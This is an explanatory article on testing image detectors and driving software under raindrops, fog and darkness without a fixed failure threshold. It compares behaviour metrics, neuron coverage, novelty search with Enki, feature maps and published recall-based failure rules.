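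The average has a related weakness, since images that hardly change have very large values of ψ and dominate it. The mean of the first two rows is 627, almost all of it from the second. Averaging the divergences before taking the inverse would avoid this. Values of ψ are also comparable only between networks tested on the same contexts, because adding a raindrop to the test can lower ψ but never raise it. An object detector returns a separate set of scores for each box, so the tester needs a rule for pairing boxes between the clean and altered images and for handling boxes that vanish.

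Divergence is still worth recording alongside recall. A raindrop that lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60 does not change recall, but it removes much of the margin, and a slightly larger raindrop might cause a miss.

### Which detector looks worst

Mahin and colleagues tested five detectors, and the results show how far these metrics can disagree. Three of the detectors belong to the YOLO family, which finds and labels objects in a single pass. The fourth, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. The fifth, DETR, uses a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of the image to every other part. The night images contain 829 pedestrians. The F-scores below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

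| Detector | mAP50 kept in bad conditions | Pedestrian recall, night | Pedestrian precision, night | Pedestrian F-score, night | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 73% | **0.25** | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8m | 75% | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| YOLO11m | 75% | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 80% | 0.39 | **0.31** | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| DETR | **69%** | 0.31 | 0.35 | **0.33** | **0.58** |

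The worst value in each column is in bold. Which model looks worst depends on what the tester records: YOLOv8n has the worst pedestrian recall, Faster R-CNN the worst precision, and DETR the worst F-score. Faster R-CNN ranks last on precision but first on recall.

Two detectors with nearly the same average precision can behave quite differently. For pedestrians at night, average precision is 0.311 for YOLOv8n and 0.312 for Faster R-CNN, but the published precision and recall imply that YOLOv8n found 208 pedestrians with about 76 false alarms, while Faster R-CNN found 323 with about 700. Part of this difference probably comes from the confidence thresholds. A developer could lower YOLOv8n's threshold to find more people, but this would also produce more false alarms.

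The first column gives average mAP50 over the four bad conditions as a share of mAP50 in clear weather. *Robust Onion* (2026) calls this ratio "relative robustness" and recommends it for comparing models because it does not depend on absolute performance. This is also a weakness, because a pedestrian's safety depends on the detector's absolute performance in bad weather. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share, 80%, but its mAP50 was lower than YOLO11m's in clear weather and in all four bad conditions. Its average over the four was 0.45, against 0.51 for YOLO11m.

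DETR comes last in three of the five columns, only partly because of the weather. Its mAP50 was 0.28 even in clear weather, half that of the next-weakest detector. Mahin and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of training rounds for all five detectors, which may not have suited DETR. The clear and bad-weather images also come from different datasets, so differences in cameras and streets may account for some of the losses.

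Averaging over object categories can hide a loss entirely. In fog, YOLO11m's mAP50 rose from 0.682 to 0.688, but average precision for pedestrians fell by 10%. A gain on buses helped offset that loss. The fog images contain only 23 buses, but the overall figure gives them the same weight as 238 pedestrians or 2,134 cars. Mahin and colleagues record the change in mAP50 as a drop of 0% because their measure of degradation replaces any improvement with zero, so readers of that column would not see the rise and look for its cause.

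### Activity inside the network

Programmers often measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by code coverage, the share of its lines that the tests run at least once. Tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, which runs the same code whatever the image shows, so *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead.

A neuron is a small unit in a layer that outputs a single number. The tester chooses a threshold and counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds the threshold for at least one test image. Neuron coverage is the number of covered neurons divided by the total. If a network has four neurons, and the first and second exceed the threshold for one image and the second and third for another, coverage is 75%. Langford set the threshold at zero because most neurons in his networks output either zero or a positive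 number.

DeepXplore searches for inputs on which several networks disagree and which also raise coverage. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes how DeepTest, a tool for testing driving networks, searches for image transformations that increase coverage. Both tools assume that inputs which activate more of the network are more likely to expose its errors. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still argues for coverage by analogy with ordinary programs, in which running more statements makes a tester more likely to find a problem. The analogy is loose because a neuron contributes to many different answers, whereas a line of code often has one identifiable purpose. Activating a neuron once therefore reveals little about whether its weights are right for the next image.

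Langford's experiments contradict the assumption for some conditions. Across different levels of brightness and contrast, neuron coverage and accuracy rose together, with a correlation above 0.5. Dimmer and greyer images activated fewer neurons and caused more errors, so a search for high coverage would favour the easier images. Langford attributes this to the alterations removing information and weakening the signals passing through the network. Unreadably dark images may account for some of the correlation. For raindrops, coverage barely varied and had no strong correlation with accuracy, probably because a drop affects only a small part of the image, even if it hides a cyclist.

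Langford also compared Enki's test images with DeepTest's and with random ones. Subtracting one set of differences from the other shows how DeepTest compared with random selection. On CIFAR-10, DeepTest's images lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.3 to 3.8 percentage points more than random images did. On KITTI, the detector's recall was about 3 points higher on DeepTest's brightness images than on random ones and 5 points higher on its contrast images, so the search for coverage had produced easier tests. Recall on raindrop images was almost the same for both. DeepTest's images were harder than random ones, by about 4 points, only when all the conditions were combined.

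Other researchers had already found that coverage could be too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%, and reports that unusual errors could still appear after full coverage. But in *DeepXplore*, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Because results vary this much, a coverage figure means little unless it is reported with the network and threshold used.

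Finer versions of coverage have not solved the problem. Some divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach, while others measure how much the network's activity on the tests differs from its activity on the training images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven such criteria with the number of faults that test sets revealed, across 210 combinations of criterion, network, dataset and test-set size. It concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. One of the measures based on differences from training activity correlated positively with faults in three of its 30 combinations.

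Coverage is easier to justify as a way to find unusual errors. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed an earlier finding that coverage-driven searches reveal fewer defects than gradient-based ones, which calculate how to change the pixels to mislead the network. But retraining on images from the gradient-based search did not repair the defects found by the coverage-driven search. The two methods apparently expose different weaknesses, so a tester who relied only on the gradient-based search would leave some of them unrepaired.

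*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) defends the general idea of neuron coverage but criticises the usual way of measuring it. The paper argues that sorting neurons into "on" and "off" discards information, and that neurons in a layer work together. Its alternative, NLC, measures how widely the outputs of each layer vary and how they vary together. NLC correlated substantially with a test set's diversity and ability to reveal defects.

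Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute that evidence. The experiments relied on the assumption that a more diverse test set must have higher coverage, but diversity and coverage are different. They also show that NLC can fall when a tester adds images. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its output. Two images that produce outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's inventors proposed updating the score only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the images. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

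These objections are serious for anyone using NLC to decide when to stop testing. They matter less for a behaviour profile, because the tester runs the same fixed set of images under every context and can calculate the variance over all of them at once. NLC's lack of an upper limit is a bigger problem for the profile, because there is no obvious way to put the score on the same scale as recall.

Enki also records the activation pattern, a list with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The pattern can distinguish cases that have the same coverage. If one raindrop activates the first half of a network's neurons and another activates the second half, coverage is 50% for both, but the patterns differ in every entry. Langford compares the pattern to the path that an ordinary program takes through its code. A different path may still lead to the same answer, so a change in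 the pattern is not evidence of failure. Patterns can only be usefully compared between runs with the same weights, because after retraining the neuron in a given position may respond to something else.

### Putting the metrics on one scale

To decide whether two raindrops cause different behaviour, the tester needs a distance between their profiles. Langford scales every value to between 0 and 1 and uses the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Each number in the profile counts equally.

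Treating every number equally gives more weight to metrics that contribute more numbers. The Euclidean distance between two sets of ten F-scores, one for each CIFAR-10 category, is at most √10, or about 3.2, while the distance between two activation patterns of a network with 10,000 neurons can reach √10,000, or 100.

| Change between two contexts | Unweighted distance | Distance after dividing each metric by its maximum |
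|---|---|---|
| All ten F-scores fall by 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 neurons switch on or off | 1.73 | 0.02 |
| 500 neurons switch on or off | 22.4 | 0.22 |

If its terms are unweighted, the distance changes more when three neurons out of 10,000 switch than when every F-score drops by half a point. A search that uses this distance could return mostly raindrops that change the network's internal activity but not its answers. In Langford's experiments, the contexts that Enki selected varied widely in both accuracy and coverage, perhaps because alterations that switch many neurons also tend to change the answers. The formula doesn't guarantee this for another network or condition.

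A simple remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is to divide each metric's contribution by its largest possible value. But a metric may never come near its maximum. If raindrops typically switch 500 neurons and change the F-scores by 0.1, the pattern still contributes about twice as much as the F-scores. The tester can instead run a pilot test with random raindrops and divide each metric by its spread in that test. However, this magnifies a metric that hardly varies in the pilot, such as neuron coverage under raindrops, until its noise counts as much as a real change in recall.

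Overlapping metrics distort the distance in a less obvious way. In the earlier example, the raindrop changed precision by 0.04 and recall by 0.30, giving a distance of 0.30. Adding the F-score to the profile raises the distance to 0.35, although the F-score is calculated from precision and recall and contains no new information.

Enlil, a later tool, trains a second network to predict how the first will behave. Langford's example specification for it lists only precision and recall, with the option of adding measures of the whole vehicle. Such a short list avoids most of the scaling problem and suits a tester who already knows that missed objects and false alarms are the harms to look for. For the raindrop, a reasonable profile would contain precision and recall for each type of object, with recall split by how far away the object is, and a single number for how much the output diverges from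 the clean-image output. The tester could store the activation patterns separately and leave them out of the distance calculation.

A profile of separate figures still involves weighting. If it has one recall figure for cars and one for pedestrians, a fall of 0.2 in either changes the profile by the same amount. A tester who considers missed pedestrians worse than missed cars can multiply the pedestrian figure by three, so that the same fall counts as 0.6, but measuring the network cannot determine that factor.

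## Searching for different behaviours without a failure threshold

A tester who has a list of behaviour metrics and a way to measure the distance between two profiles can start searching for informative raindrops, even if nobody has decided how low recall may fall. The tester collects contexts that make the detector behave in as many different ways as possible, examines them, and only then decides which behaviour is unacceptable.

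A tester could instead search for the raindrop that gives the lowest recall, which doesn't require a threshold either. But the tester would have to decide in advance that recall is what matters, and the search would tend to return many versions of one very bad drop, such as a large one in the middle of the image. Anyone who later has to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour needs examples of both, including drops that lower recall only slightly.

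### From mazes to weather

The method comes from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly make altered copies of the better ones, usually those closer to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that a goal can mislead the search. Suppose a robot has to leave a maze, and the algorithm favours robots that finish closest to the exit. If a dead end stops just short of the exit, robots that enter it score well and the algorithm keeps refining them, even though the route out first leads away from the exit.

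Novelty search favours robots that finish somewhere no earlier robot has finished, regardless of where the exit is. After a few robots have ended up in the dead end, finishing there is no longer new, so the search favours robots that finish elsewhere. In maze and two-legged walking tasks, Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than searching for the goal.

Lehman and Stanley ignored their goal during the search, but they could still check afterwards whether a robot had left the maze. Testers use novelty search for a different reason, because they have no such check until somebody defines failure. The maze result is therefore evidence that novelty search can find a wide range of behaviour, but not that the behaviour will matter to anyone. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that searching for novelty alone does no better than searching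 for a goal in tasks with very many possible states and actions, so researchers often combine the two in such tasks. This is less of a worry for a raindrop, which has only four parameters, than for a simulation of a whole street.

Ramirez, Jensen and colleagues (2011), in *Automatically exploring how uncertainty impacts behavior of dynamically adaptive systems*, applied novelty search to environmental conditions with a tool called Loki. They studied systems that monitor themselves and their surroundings while running. Unexpected conditions can distort the sensor readings these systems use to assess themselves, and Ramirez and colleagues argued that nobody could list every combination of conditions in advance. Loki searches for conditions that lead to different behaviours, and it describes those behaviours using a model of the system's goals. Betty Cheng of Michigan State University worked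 on Loki and later supervised the dissertation in which Langford credits Loki as the inspiration for Enki.

Other testing tools use novelty search, but Langford notes that they look for variety in the test settings rather than in the resulting behaviour. For raindrops, that would produce drops of many sizes and positions, many of them with the same effect on the detector. Enki compares behaviour, so it can keep two almost identical drops if a small shift in position makes the detector miss a cyclist.

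### How Enki works

Langford calls the numbers that describe a context its genome and the resulting behaviour profile its phenome. Enki scales the values in both to between 0 and 1. For a raindrop, the genome (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.02) describes a small, sharp drop in the centre of the image. The search runs as follows, using Langford's settings.

1. Enki creates a population of 10 random contexts.
2. It chooses parents in small tournaments of three comparisons, which favour contexts with more unusual behaviour.
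3. It joins the beginning of one parent's genome to the end of another's. If the other parent is a large, blurred drop near the edge, with the genome (0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7), a cut after the second number can produce (0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.7), a large, blurred drop in the centre.
4. It gives each number in the new genome a 14% chance of a random shift of up to 20%. With four numbers, about 45% of new genomes change in at least one place.
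5. It applies each new context to a sample of training images, runs the network on them, and records F-scores, neuron coverage and the activation pattern.
6. It compares each profile with an archive of profiles from earlier contexts and adds those that are different enough. When the archive holds more than 50, it discards the ones that add least to its diversity.

Enki repeats steps 2 to 6 for 50 generations. A run therefore evaluates about 500 contexts, each on the whole sample of images, and keeps at most 50. The threshold in step 6 sets how different a profile must be, regardless of whether the behaviour is good or bad.

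The novelty score in step 6 is the average distance from a profile p to its k nearest neighbours in the archive:

novelty(p) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) ÷ k

where d₁ is the Euclidean distance to the nearest archived profile, d₂ the distance to the next nearest, and so on. Langford used k = 3. The example below uses k = 2 and profiles with only two values, recall and precision. Suppose the archive holds three profiles:

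- (0.88, 0.77), which is how Langford's KITTI detector performed on unaltered images, so this drop had no effect
- (0.85, 0.75), from a drop with a slight effect
- (0.40, 0.80), from a drop that made the detector miss most objects.

A new drop gives (0.86, 0.76). This profile is √(0.02² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.022 from the first profile and √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014 from the second. The average distance is 0.018, so the drop adds almost no new behaviour. The table compares it with three other candidates.

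| Candidate (recall, precision) | Two nearest distances | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.86, 0.76) | 0.014 and 0.022 | 0.018 |
| (0.70, 0.77) | 0.151 and 0.180 | 0.17 |
| (0.99, 0.98) | 0.237 and 0.269 | 0.25 |
| (0.55, 0.30) | 0.522 and 0.541 | 0.53 |

The drop in the last row makes the detector miss many objects and report many that do not exist. It gets the highest score because nothing in the archive resembles it. But the drop in the third row, which makes the detector nearly perfect, scores higher than the drop in the second row, which lowers recall by 18 points. This happens because a difference in any direction raises the score. Near-black images can also score highly, even if nobody could make out what they show.

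An unusually good result can still be useful because it may expose a mistake in the test, which would be the most likely explanation if a raindrop appeared to raise recall to 0.99. But good results take up some of the archive's 50 places, and a tester with little time would rather see losses in recall. Sorting the finished archive by recall puts the losses first, although it can't recover contexts that Enki discarded to make room.

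The number of neighbours, k, also affects what Enki keeps, because a larger k lets in more near-copies before their scores drop. Suppose k is 2, (0.55, 0.30) enters the archive, and the next candidate is a near-copy at (0.56, 0.31). Only one of its two nearest neighbours is close, so it still scores 0.26. Once it enters, another near-copy at (0.54, 0.30) scores only 0.016.

Langford plotted the archived raindrops as the search progressed. The first generation was random, but by the 30th the archive consisted mainly of large drops towards the centre of the image, which gave the widest range of accuracy. This finding is useful to a developer, but the archive isn't a sample of real rain. If 20 of its 50 drops cause failures, that doesn't mean 40% of the drops on a real lens would.

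Langford describes Enki as a black-box tool, meaning that it doesn't need to know how the tested system works inside. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* describes Enki as relying on information from inside the network, unlike its own approach. Both descriptions are defensible, because the search only needs a list of numbers, but some of those numbers were neuron outputs in Langford's experiments. A tester who can't see inside a supplier's detector could run the same search using only recall and precision.

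### What Enki found

Langford's 2022 dissertation used networks that were already a few years old. The CIFAR-10 classifier was ResNet-20, a small version of a 2015 design. The KITTI detector was RetinaNet, published in 2017, which used the larger ResNet-50 to extract image features. Current detectors may be vulnerable to different raindrops, so the experiments are better evidence about the search than about current detectors.

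For each condition, Langford made three altered versions of the test images: one with contexts from Enki, one with random contexts and one with DeepTest, the tool that searches for high neuron coverage. The table shows how many percentage points lower, on average, the network scored on Enki's images than on the others.

| Condition | CIFAR-10 accuracy, against random | CIFAR-10 accuracy, against DeepTest | KITTI recall, against random | KITTI recall, against DeepTest |
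|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 52.8 | 50.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Contrast | 48.4 | 44.6 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Raindrop | 17.9 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| All combined | 37.9 | 37.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

Enki's images were harder in every case, and Langford found the differences statistically significant. Enki chose its contexts using training images, and the differences appeared on separate test images, so the difficulty of those contexts was not specific to a few photographs. DeepTest ties each alteration to one source image, which makes it harder to draw a general conclusion such as "large drops near the centre cause trouble".

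Simple arithmetic can explain much of why a search for variety finds harder tests. Suppose nine in ten random raindrops leave accuracy at 90% and the tenth lowers it to 50%. Average accuracy for random drops is then 86%. An archive of drops spread evenly between 50% and 90% accuracy averages 70%, which is 16 points lower, even though the search didn't target errors. Langford's plots fit this explanation. Most random contexts clustered where accuracy and neuron coverage were high, while Enki's were spread more evenly.

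The comparison also does not show how much of the gain came from evolution. Enki filled its archive of 50 from about 500 attempts, while the random contexts were not selected from a larger pool. A stricter test would draw 500 random contexts, run the network on all of them and keep the 50 with the most varied profiles. Because there are only four raindrop parameters, this might come close to Enki's result. It would also be simpler to run, because each context could be evaluated without waiting for a previous generation.

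Langford then tested whether the archive could improve the networks. Langford trained new networks with the same structure as the originals, altering about half the training images with contexts picked at random from Enki's archive. Other networks were trained in the same way, but with random contexts instead of archived ones. Both kinds made fewer errors than the originals on altered images.

The main comparison used ψ, Langford's measure of how little a network's output changes. For CIFAR-10, training with Enki's contexts raised ψ by 2.67 to 4.99 over the original network, depending on the condition. This was 0.45 to 1.68 more than the gain from training with random contexts, so most of the improvement came from training on altered images at all, and a smaller part from choosing them with Enki. A higher ψ doesn't guarantee more correct answers.

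The KITTI retraining results are much weaker evidence. Langford reports at least ten trials for each method, but the published averages, standard deviations and t-values are consistent only if several KITTI comparisons used two pairs of trials. For raindrops, the network trained with Enki's contexts beat the original network by 1.19 and beat the network trained with random contexts by 2.38. Taken literally, these figures mean training on random raindrops made the detector less robust than no raindrop training, which contradicts Langford's general finding that random contexts helped. With two pairs of trials, this contradiction could easily be due to chance. The CIFAR-10 test results in the table above are stronger evidence, since their figures imply nine or ten pairs each.

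Enki's archive can also guide physical tests. Langford suggests putting real drops of water on the lens at the sizes and positions the search found. This would require far fewer photographs than testing drops across the whole lens, and it would show whether the simulated drops had exaggerated the effect.

### Mapping where failures occur

A raindrop on the left of the image and one on the right can produce identical behaviour profiles if they hide the same share of cyclists. Enki is therefore unlikely to keep both, but an engineer deciding which part of the lens to heat or wipe needs to know about both. That engineer would want a map of the conditions showing the detector's behaviour at every point.

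In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) built such maps for a network that reads handwritten digits and for a simulated car that steers by camera. The user chooses two or more features, such as the boldness of a digit and how broken up its strokes are, and divides the range of each into steps to form a grid. The search repeatedly picks a filled cell, slightly changes its image, and works out which cell the new image belongs to. If that cell is empty or holds an image on which the network does better, the search puts the new image there. At the end, each filled cell holds the image on which the network did worst among those found with that combination of features.

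For a raindrop, the axes could be the drop's radius and its distance from the centre. To find the worst drop in each cell, the search needs a measure of how close the network is to a mistake. For handwritten digits, Zohdinasab and colleagues used the network's confidence in the right digit minus its highest confidence in any other. If a network gives a handwritten 5 a confidence of 0.55 for "5" and 0.40 for "6", the result is 0.15. The result is negative when the network misreads the digit. For the car, they used half the lane's width minus the car's distance from the middle of the lane, so a negative value means the car has left its lane.

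This method therefore needs a definition of failure for each image or drive before it starts. It doesn't need a limit on recall, because the user can decide how many failures are too many after seeing the finished map.

The map can also show how reliably a combination of features causes failures. For each cell, Zohdinasab and colleagues calculated the share of generated inputs that made the system fail. They marked a cell as high-risk if the share was above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.65. With a 95% interval, 18 failures in 20 tests would qualify, but nine in ten would not, because the interval would extend down to about 0.60. A developer could then say that drops of a certain size near the centre are high-risk, with less risk of being misled by a few unlucky tests.

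In one-hour runs on handwritten fives, DeepHyperion found between 1,163 and 7,292 failures on average, depending on the pair of features. DLFuzz, which alters pixels directly, found 111, and DeepJanus found 43. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) introduced DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar inputs that the network treats differently and also rewards variety. In ten-hour runs on the car, DeepHyperion found between 140 and 213 failures, and DeepJanus found 5. DeepHyperion's failures were also generally further apart on the map, so the larger totals were not just repeats of one mistake.

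### More failures or more kinds of failure

Some teams can define failure before they test. For example, a car that hits another vehicle has failed, and the team doesn't need an archive of odd behaviour to recognise that. Variety is still useful in that case, because a search for collisions alone may keep finding the same collision.

Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023), in *BehAVExplor*, measured the downside of searching for varied behaviour. They tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator by changing the routes and speeds of the surrounding vehicles. They gave Apollo the true positions of those vehicles instead of sensor data, so their results concern its planning, not its perception. A drive failed if the car hit another vehicle, touched a prohibited line or did not reach its destination.

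To compare two drives, the tool records quantities such as speed and heading every tenth of a second and summarises each one-second window with eight statistics per quantity, including the average and the variance. A clustering program then sorts the windows into ten groups, each representing a type of motion, so a drive becomes a sequence of group numbers. To calculate the distance between two drives, the tool counts the positions at which their sequences differ, adds the difference in length, and divides the total by the length of the longer sequence. For example, the sequences 1, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 2, 4, 4 differ in two positions and by one in length, so their distance is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The tool keeps a drive to modify further if it is more than 0.4 away from all earlier ones, or if it comes closer to a failure than the drive it was made from.

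Cheng and colleagues then removed the comparison of behaviour and ran the search again. The table gives averages over five 12-hour runs.

| Driving task | Failures, with comparison | Failures, without | Kinds of failure, with comparison | Kinds of failure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across a junction | 63.6 | 68.8 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| Left turn at a junction | 78.0 | 87.8 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
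| Following a lane | 50.2 | 58.8 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Changing lanes | 61.6 | 66.0 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

Across the four tasks, the search without the comparison found 11% more failures but 37% fewer kinds of failure. The researchers sorted the failures into kinds by hand, so the 37% figure depends on their judgement. Over all the runs, the full tool found 16 kinds, against 12 for the best existing tool and 10 for random changes. One kind was a collision with a slow vehicle that Apollo had treated as stationary. Another was a failure to arrive in time because the car stayed behind a slow vehicle instead of overtaking. Each counts as one kind, although the collision is plainly worse.

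Cheng and colleagues also report a weak negative correlation (−0.22 to −0.28) between how different a drive was and its failure score, and take it as further evidence that variety and failure conflict. But they define the score so that lower values are closer to failure. If they used it that way here, a negative correlation would mean that unusual drives tended to come closer to failing. The experiment in the table is clearer evidence.

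INDAGO-Nexus, a more recent tool, makes the same trade in a different way. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) tested it on three simulated systems that had learned by trial and error: a parking car, a car on a track and a walking robot. The tool uses a small network to predict from a test's settings whether the system will fail, and searches for settings that are likely to cause failure and unlike those already chosen. It measures variety in the settings, such as a car's starting position, because this doesn't require running the simulation.

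| System | Failures, INDAGO-Nexus | Failures, INDAGO | Kinds, INDAGO-Nexus | Kinds, INDAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking car | 10 | 14.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Walking robot | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For the car on the track, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 5.5 kinds of failure over 50 runs, against 3 for INDAGO, the earlier version, which searches only for likely failures. INDAGO-Nexus's median time to the first failure was a third of INDAGO's. A program counted the kinds by grouping the paths that the systems took when they failed. The number of kinds that INDAGO-Nexus found varied widely between runs, with an interquartile range of 6.

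In both cars, varied settings led to more varied failures, even though the tool never compared behaviour during its search. That is encouraging for a tester who can't feasibly run a detector on thousands of images for every raindrop. But the approach didn't work for the walking robot, where varying the starting posture didn't reveal a second kind of fall. Bartlett and colleagues describe the robot as hard for every method they tried.

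Whether it is better to find fewer failures of more kinds depends on how the engineer will use them. Someone repairing ordinary code learns little from a fifteenth example of the same planning mistake. Someone retraining a network may want many examples of each mistake, and could use a varied search to find the different kinds, then generate more examples of each. Engineers can't use either set of failures to estimate how often the car will fail on the road, because both searches deliberately choose unusual cases.

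### Who decides what counts as different

*EvoDriver* (2026), a later tool from Michigan State University, again searches without a definition of failure. It evolves the driver of another vehicle, which might cut in or slow down unexpectedly, and keeps the drivers that provoke the most varied responses from the car under test. Its demonstrations include a merging lane and a junction where the roads meet at an angle. The developers argue that this approach avoids the bias of choosing a search objective and the work of tuning one. They report that it revealed undesirable behaviour that other tests might have missed.

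This is an advantage over a search for collisions, which is not designed to find a car that brakes hard for no reason. But somebody still has to choose which of the car's responses to record. If the list contains speed and steering angle but not distance from the kerb, two drives that differ only in how close the car came to the kerb will look the same. *AI-GAs* (2019), an essay on how evolution-like methods might produce general artificial intelligence, says that someone has to define a space of behaviour in which diversity is interesting. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) warns that choosing behaviour descriptors is not straightforward. The tester's beliefs about what could go wrong therefore still influence the search, through the choice of metrics instead of the goal.

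This choice can have a large effect. In one of Cheng and colleagues' driving tasks, the search found five kinds of failure when it described behaviour one instant at a time, which can't show whether a car is in the middle of overtaking. It found seven with half-second windows, ten with one-second windows and eight with 1.5-second windows.

Raindrop tests on separate photographs have the same weakness. Suppose a detector finds a cyclist in every other frame for ten seconds under one drop, but under another finds him for five seconds and then misses him for five. Recall is 0.50 both times, so a profile without a measure of time is identical for the two drops. A planner that keeps the last few frames in memory might cope with the first drop but not with the second.

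DeepHyperion's maps also depend on the chosen features. The 140 to 213 failures of the simulated car occupied as few as 10.5 cells on average with one pair of features, but 53.4 cells when the axes were the car's average distance from the middle of the lane and the variability of its steering. A developer could therefore report about ten different failures or more than fifty, depending on the map. Using the same map for every tool at least makes the comparison between them consistent, and *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) used feature maps to compare the variety of failures that competing tools found.

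Zohdinasab and colleagues tried to make the choice of features less subjective. For the digits, three of them independently described 30 images, with two people looking at each, and then discussed their disagreements. They initially listed boldness, smoothness and discontinuity, and added rotation during the discussion. They then rated another 600 images and looked for a formula that matched their ratings of each feature. The best formula for discontinuity had a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings. For smoothness, the two raters roughly agreed on only 66% of the images and the best formula had a correlation of 0.05, so the team dropped it. The finished maps therefore could not show any effect smoothness may have on how well the network reads a digit.

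A tester could use the same procedure for a detector in the rain. Before the tester chose the metrics, several people would look at the detector's output under a few dozen random drops and write down every way it changed. They might notice that the box around a cyclist sometimes shifts towards the kerb but still overlaps the correct box enough to count as a detection. Precision and recall would not change, so a search using only those metrics would not distinguish the drop from a harmless one. If the tester adds the average position error to the profile and runs the search again, drops that shift the box can enter the archive.

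## Setting the limits that count as failure

Enki's archive shows how a detector's behaviour varies from one raindrop to the next, but not whether a recall of 0.70 is acceptable. Someone has to divide the range of behaviour into categories and decide which are failures. Two later tools from Michigan State University, Enlil and MoDALAS, come with examples of rules for doing this. Enlil needs the categories to train its second network, and MoDALAS uses that network's predictions to set how cautiously a small rover should drive.

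### Two published rules

Both rules compare a detector's recall on the same validation images with and without the condition.

| Tool | Category | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Enlil | 1, "expected object misdetection" | Overall recall falls by more than 5% |
| Enlil | 2, "expected pedestrian misdetection" | Overall recall falls by 5% or less, but pedestrian recall falls by more than 1% |
| Enlil | 3, "expected successful detection" | All other cases |
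| MoDALAS | 0, "little impact" | Overall recall falls by less than 5% |
| MoDALAS | 1, "degraded" | Overall recall falls by at least 5% but less than 10% |
| MoDALAS | 2, "compromised" | Overall recall falls by 10% or more |

MoDALAS describes degraded performance as less than ideal and compromised performance as unacceptable, so only compromised performance is strictly a failure.

Suppose a test set contains 900 vehicles and 100 pedestrians. On clean images the detector finds 94% of the vehicles and 70% of the pedestrians, the same rates as Langford's detector on KITTI. In fog it finds the same vehicles but misses 40 more pedestrians, all still visible to a person.

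| | Clean | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles found | 846 of 900 | 846 of 900 |
| Pedestrians found | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Overall recall | 0.916 | 0.876 |

Overall recall has fallen by four percentage points, so MoDALAS's rule classes the fog as having "little impact". Enlil's rule puts it in category 2 because pedestrian recall has fallen by 40 points. Even if the detector missed all 70 pedestrians, overall recall would fall by only seven points. MoDALAS would class that as "degraded", and the rover would slow down instead of stopping.

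The result also depends on the proportion of pedestrians in the test images. If a quarter of the objects were pedestrians, the same 40-point fall in pedestrian recall would lower overall recall by ten points, and the fog would count as "compromised".

Enlil's rule handles this case better, but it checks overall recall first, so it can put different failures in the same category. If the fog hid 20 vehicles as well as the 40 pedestrians, overall recall would fall by six points and the rule would move the fog to category 1. Fog that hid 60 vehicles and no pedestrians would also be in category 1. An engineer who sees only the category can't tell these two cases apart. A fourth category for losses of both kinds would solve the problem.

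Neither rule includes false alarms, so fog that made the detector report dozens of imaginary pedestrians could still count as harmless. Langford presents these categories as examples and leaves the choice to the user, who needs at least one for each response the vehicle can make. The limits of 1%, 5% and 10% are experimental settings that Langford does not derive from a safety requirement.

### The choices inside a limit

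"A fall of 5%" can mean five percentage points or 5% of the original value. The difference hardly matters for a recall of 0.88, where the first reading sets the limit at 0.83 and the second at 0.836, but it matters much more for a weak detector. Pedestrian recall for the smallest detector that Mahin and colleagues tested fell from 0.45 in clear weather to 0.25 at night, a drop of 20 percentage points, or 44% of the original value. For a very good detector, the number of misses is more informative than either figure. A fall from 0.98 to 0.96 is "little impact" in MoDALAS's terms, but it doubles the number of people the detector misses.

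Both rules compare the detector with itself. This isolates the effect of the fog, but a poor detector can pass easily. One that finds 20 of 100 pedestrians on clean images and the same 20 in fog belongs in Enlil's category for successful detection, as long as it still finds the vehicles. It would fail an absolute limit, such as a pedestrian recall of at least 0.80. But Langford's KITTI detector would break that limit even in clear weather, so nearly every raindrop would count as a failure and the tester would learn little about rain. A tester can use an absolute limit to decide whether the detector is good enough, and a relative one to decide whether the fog caused the failure.

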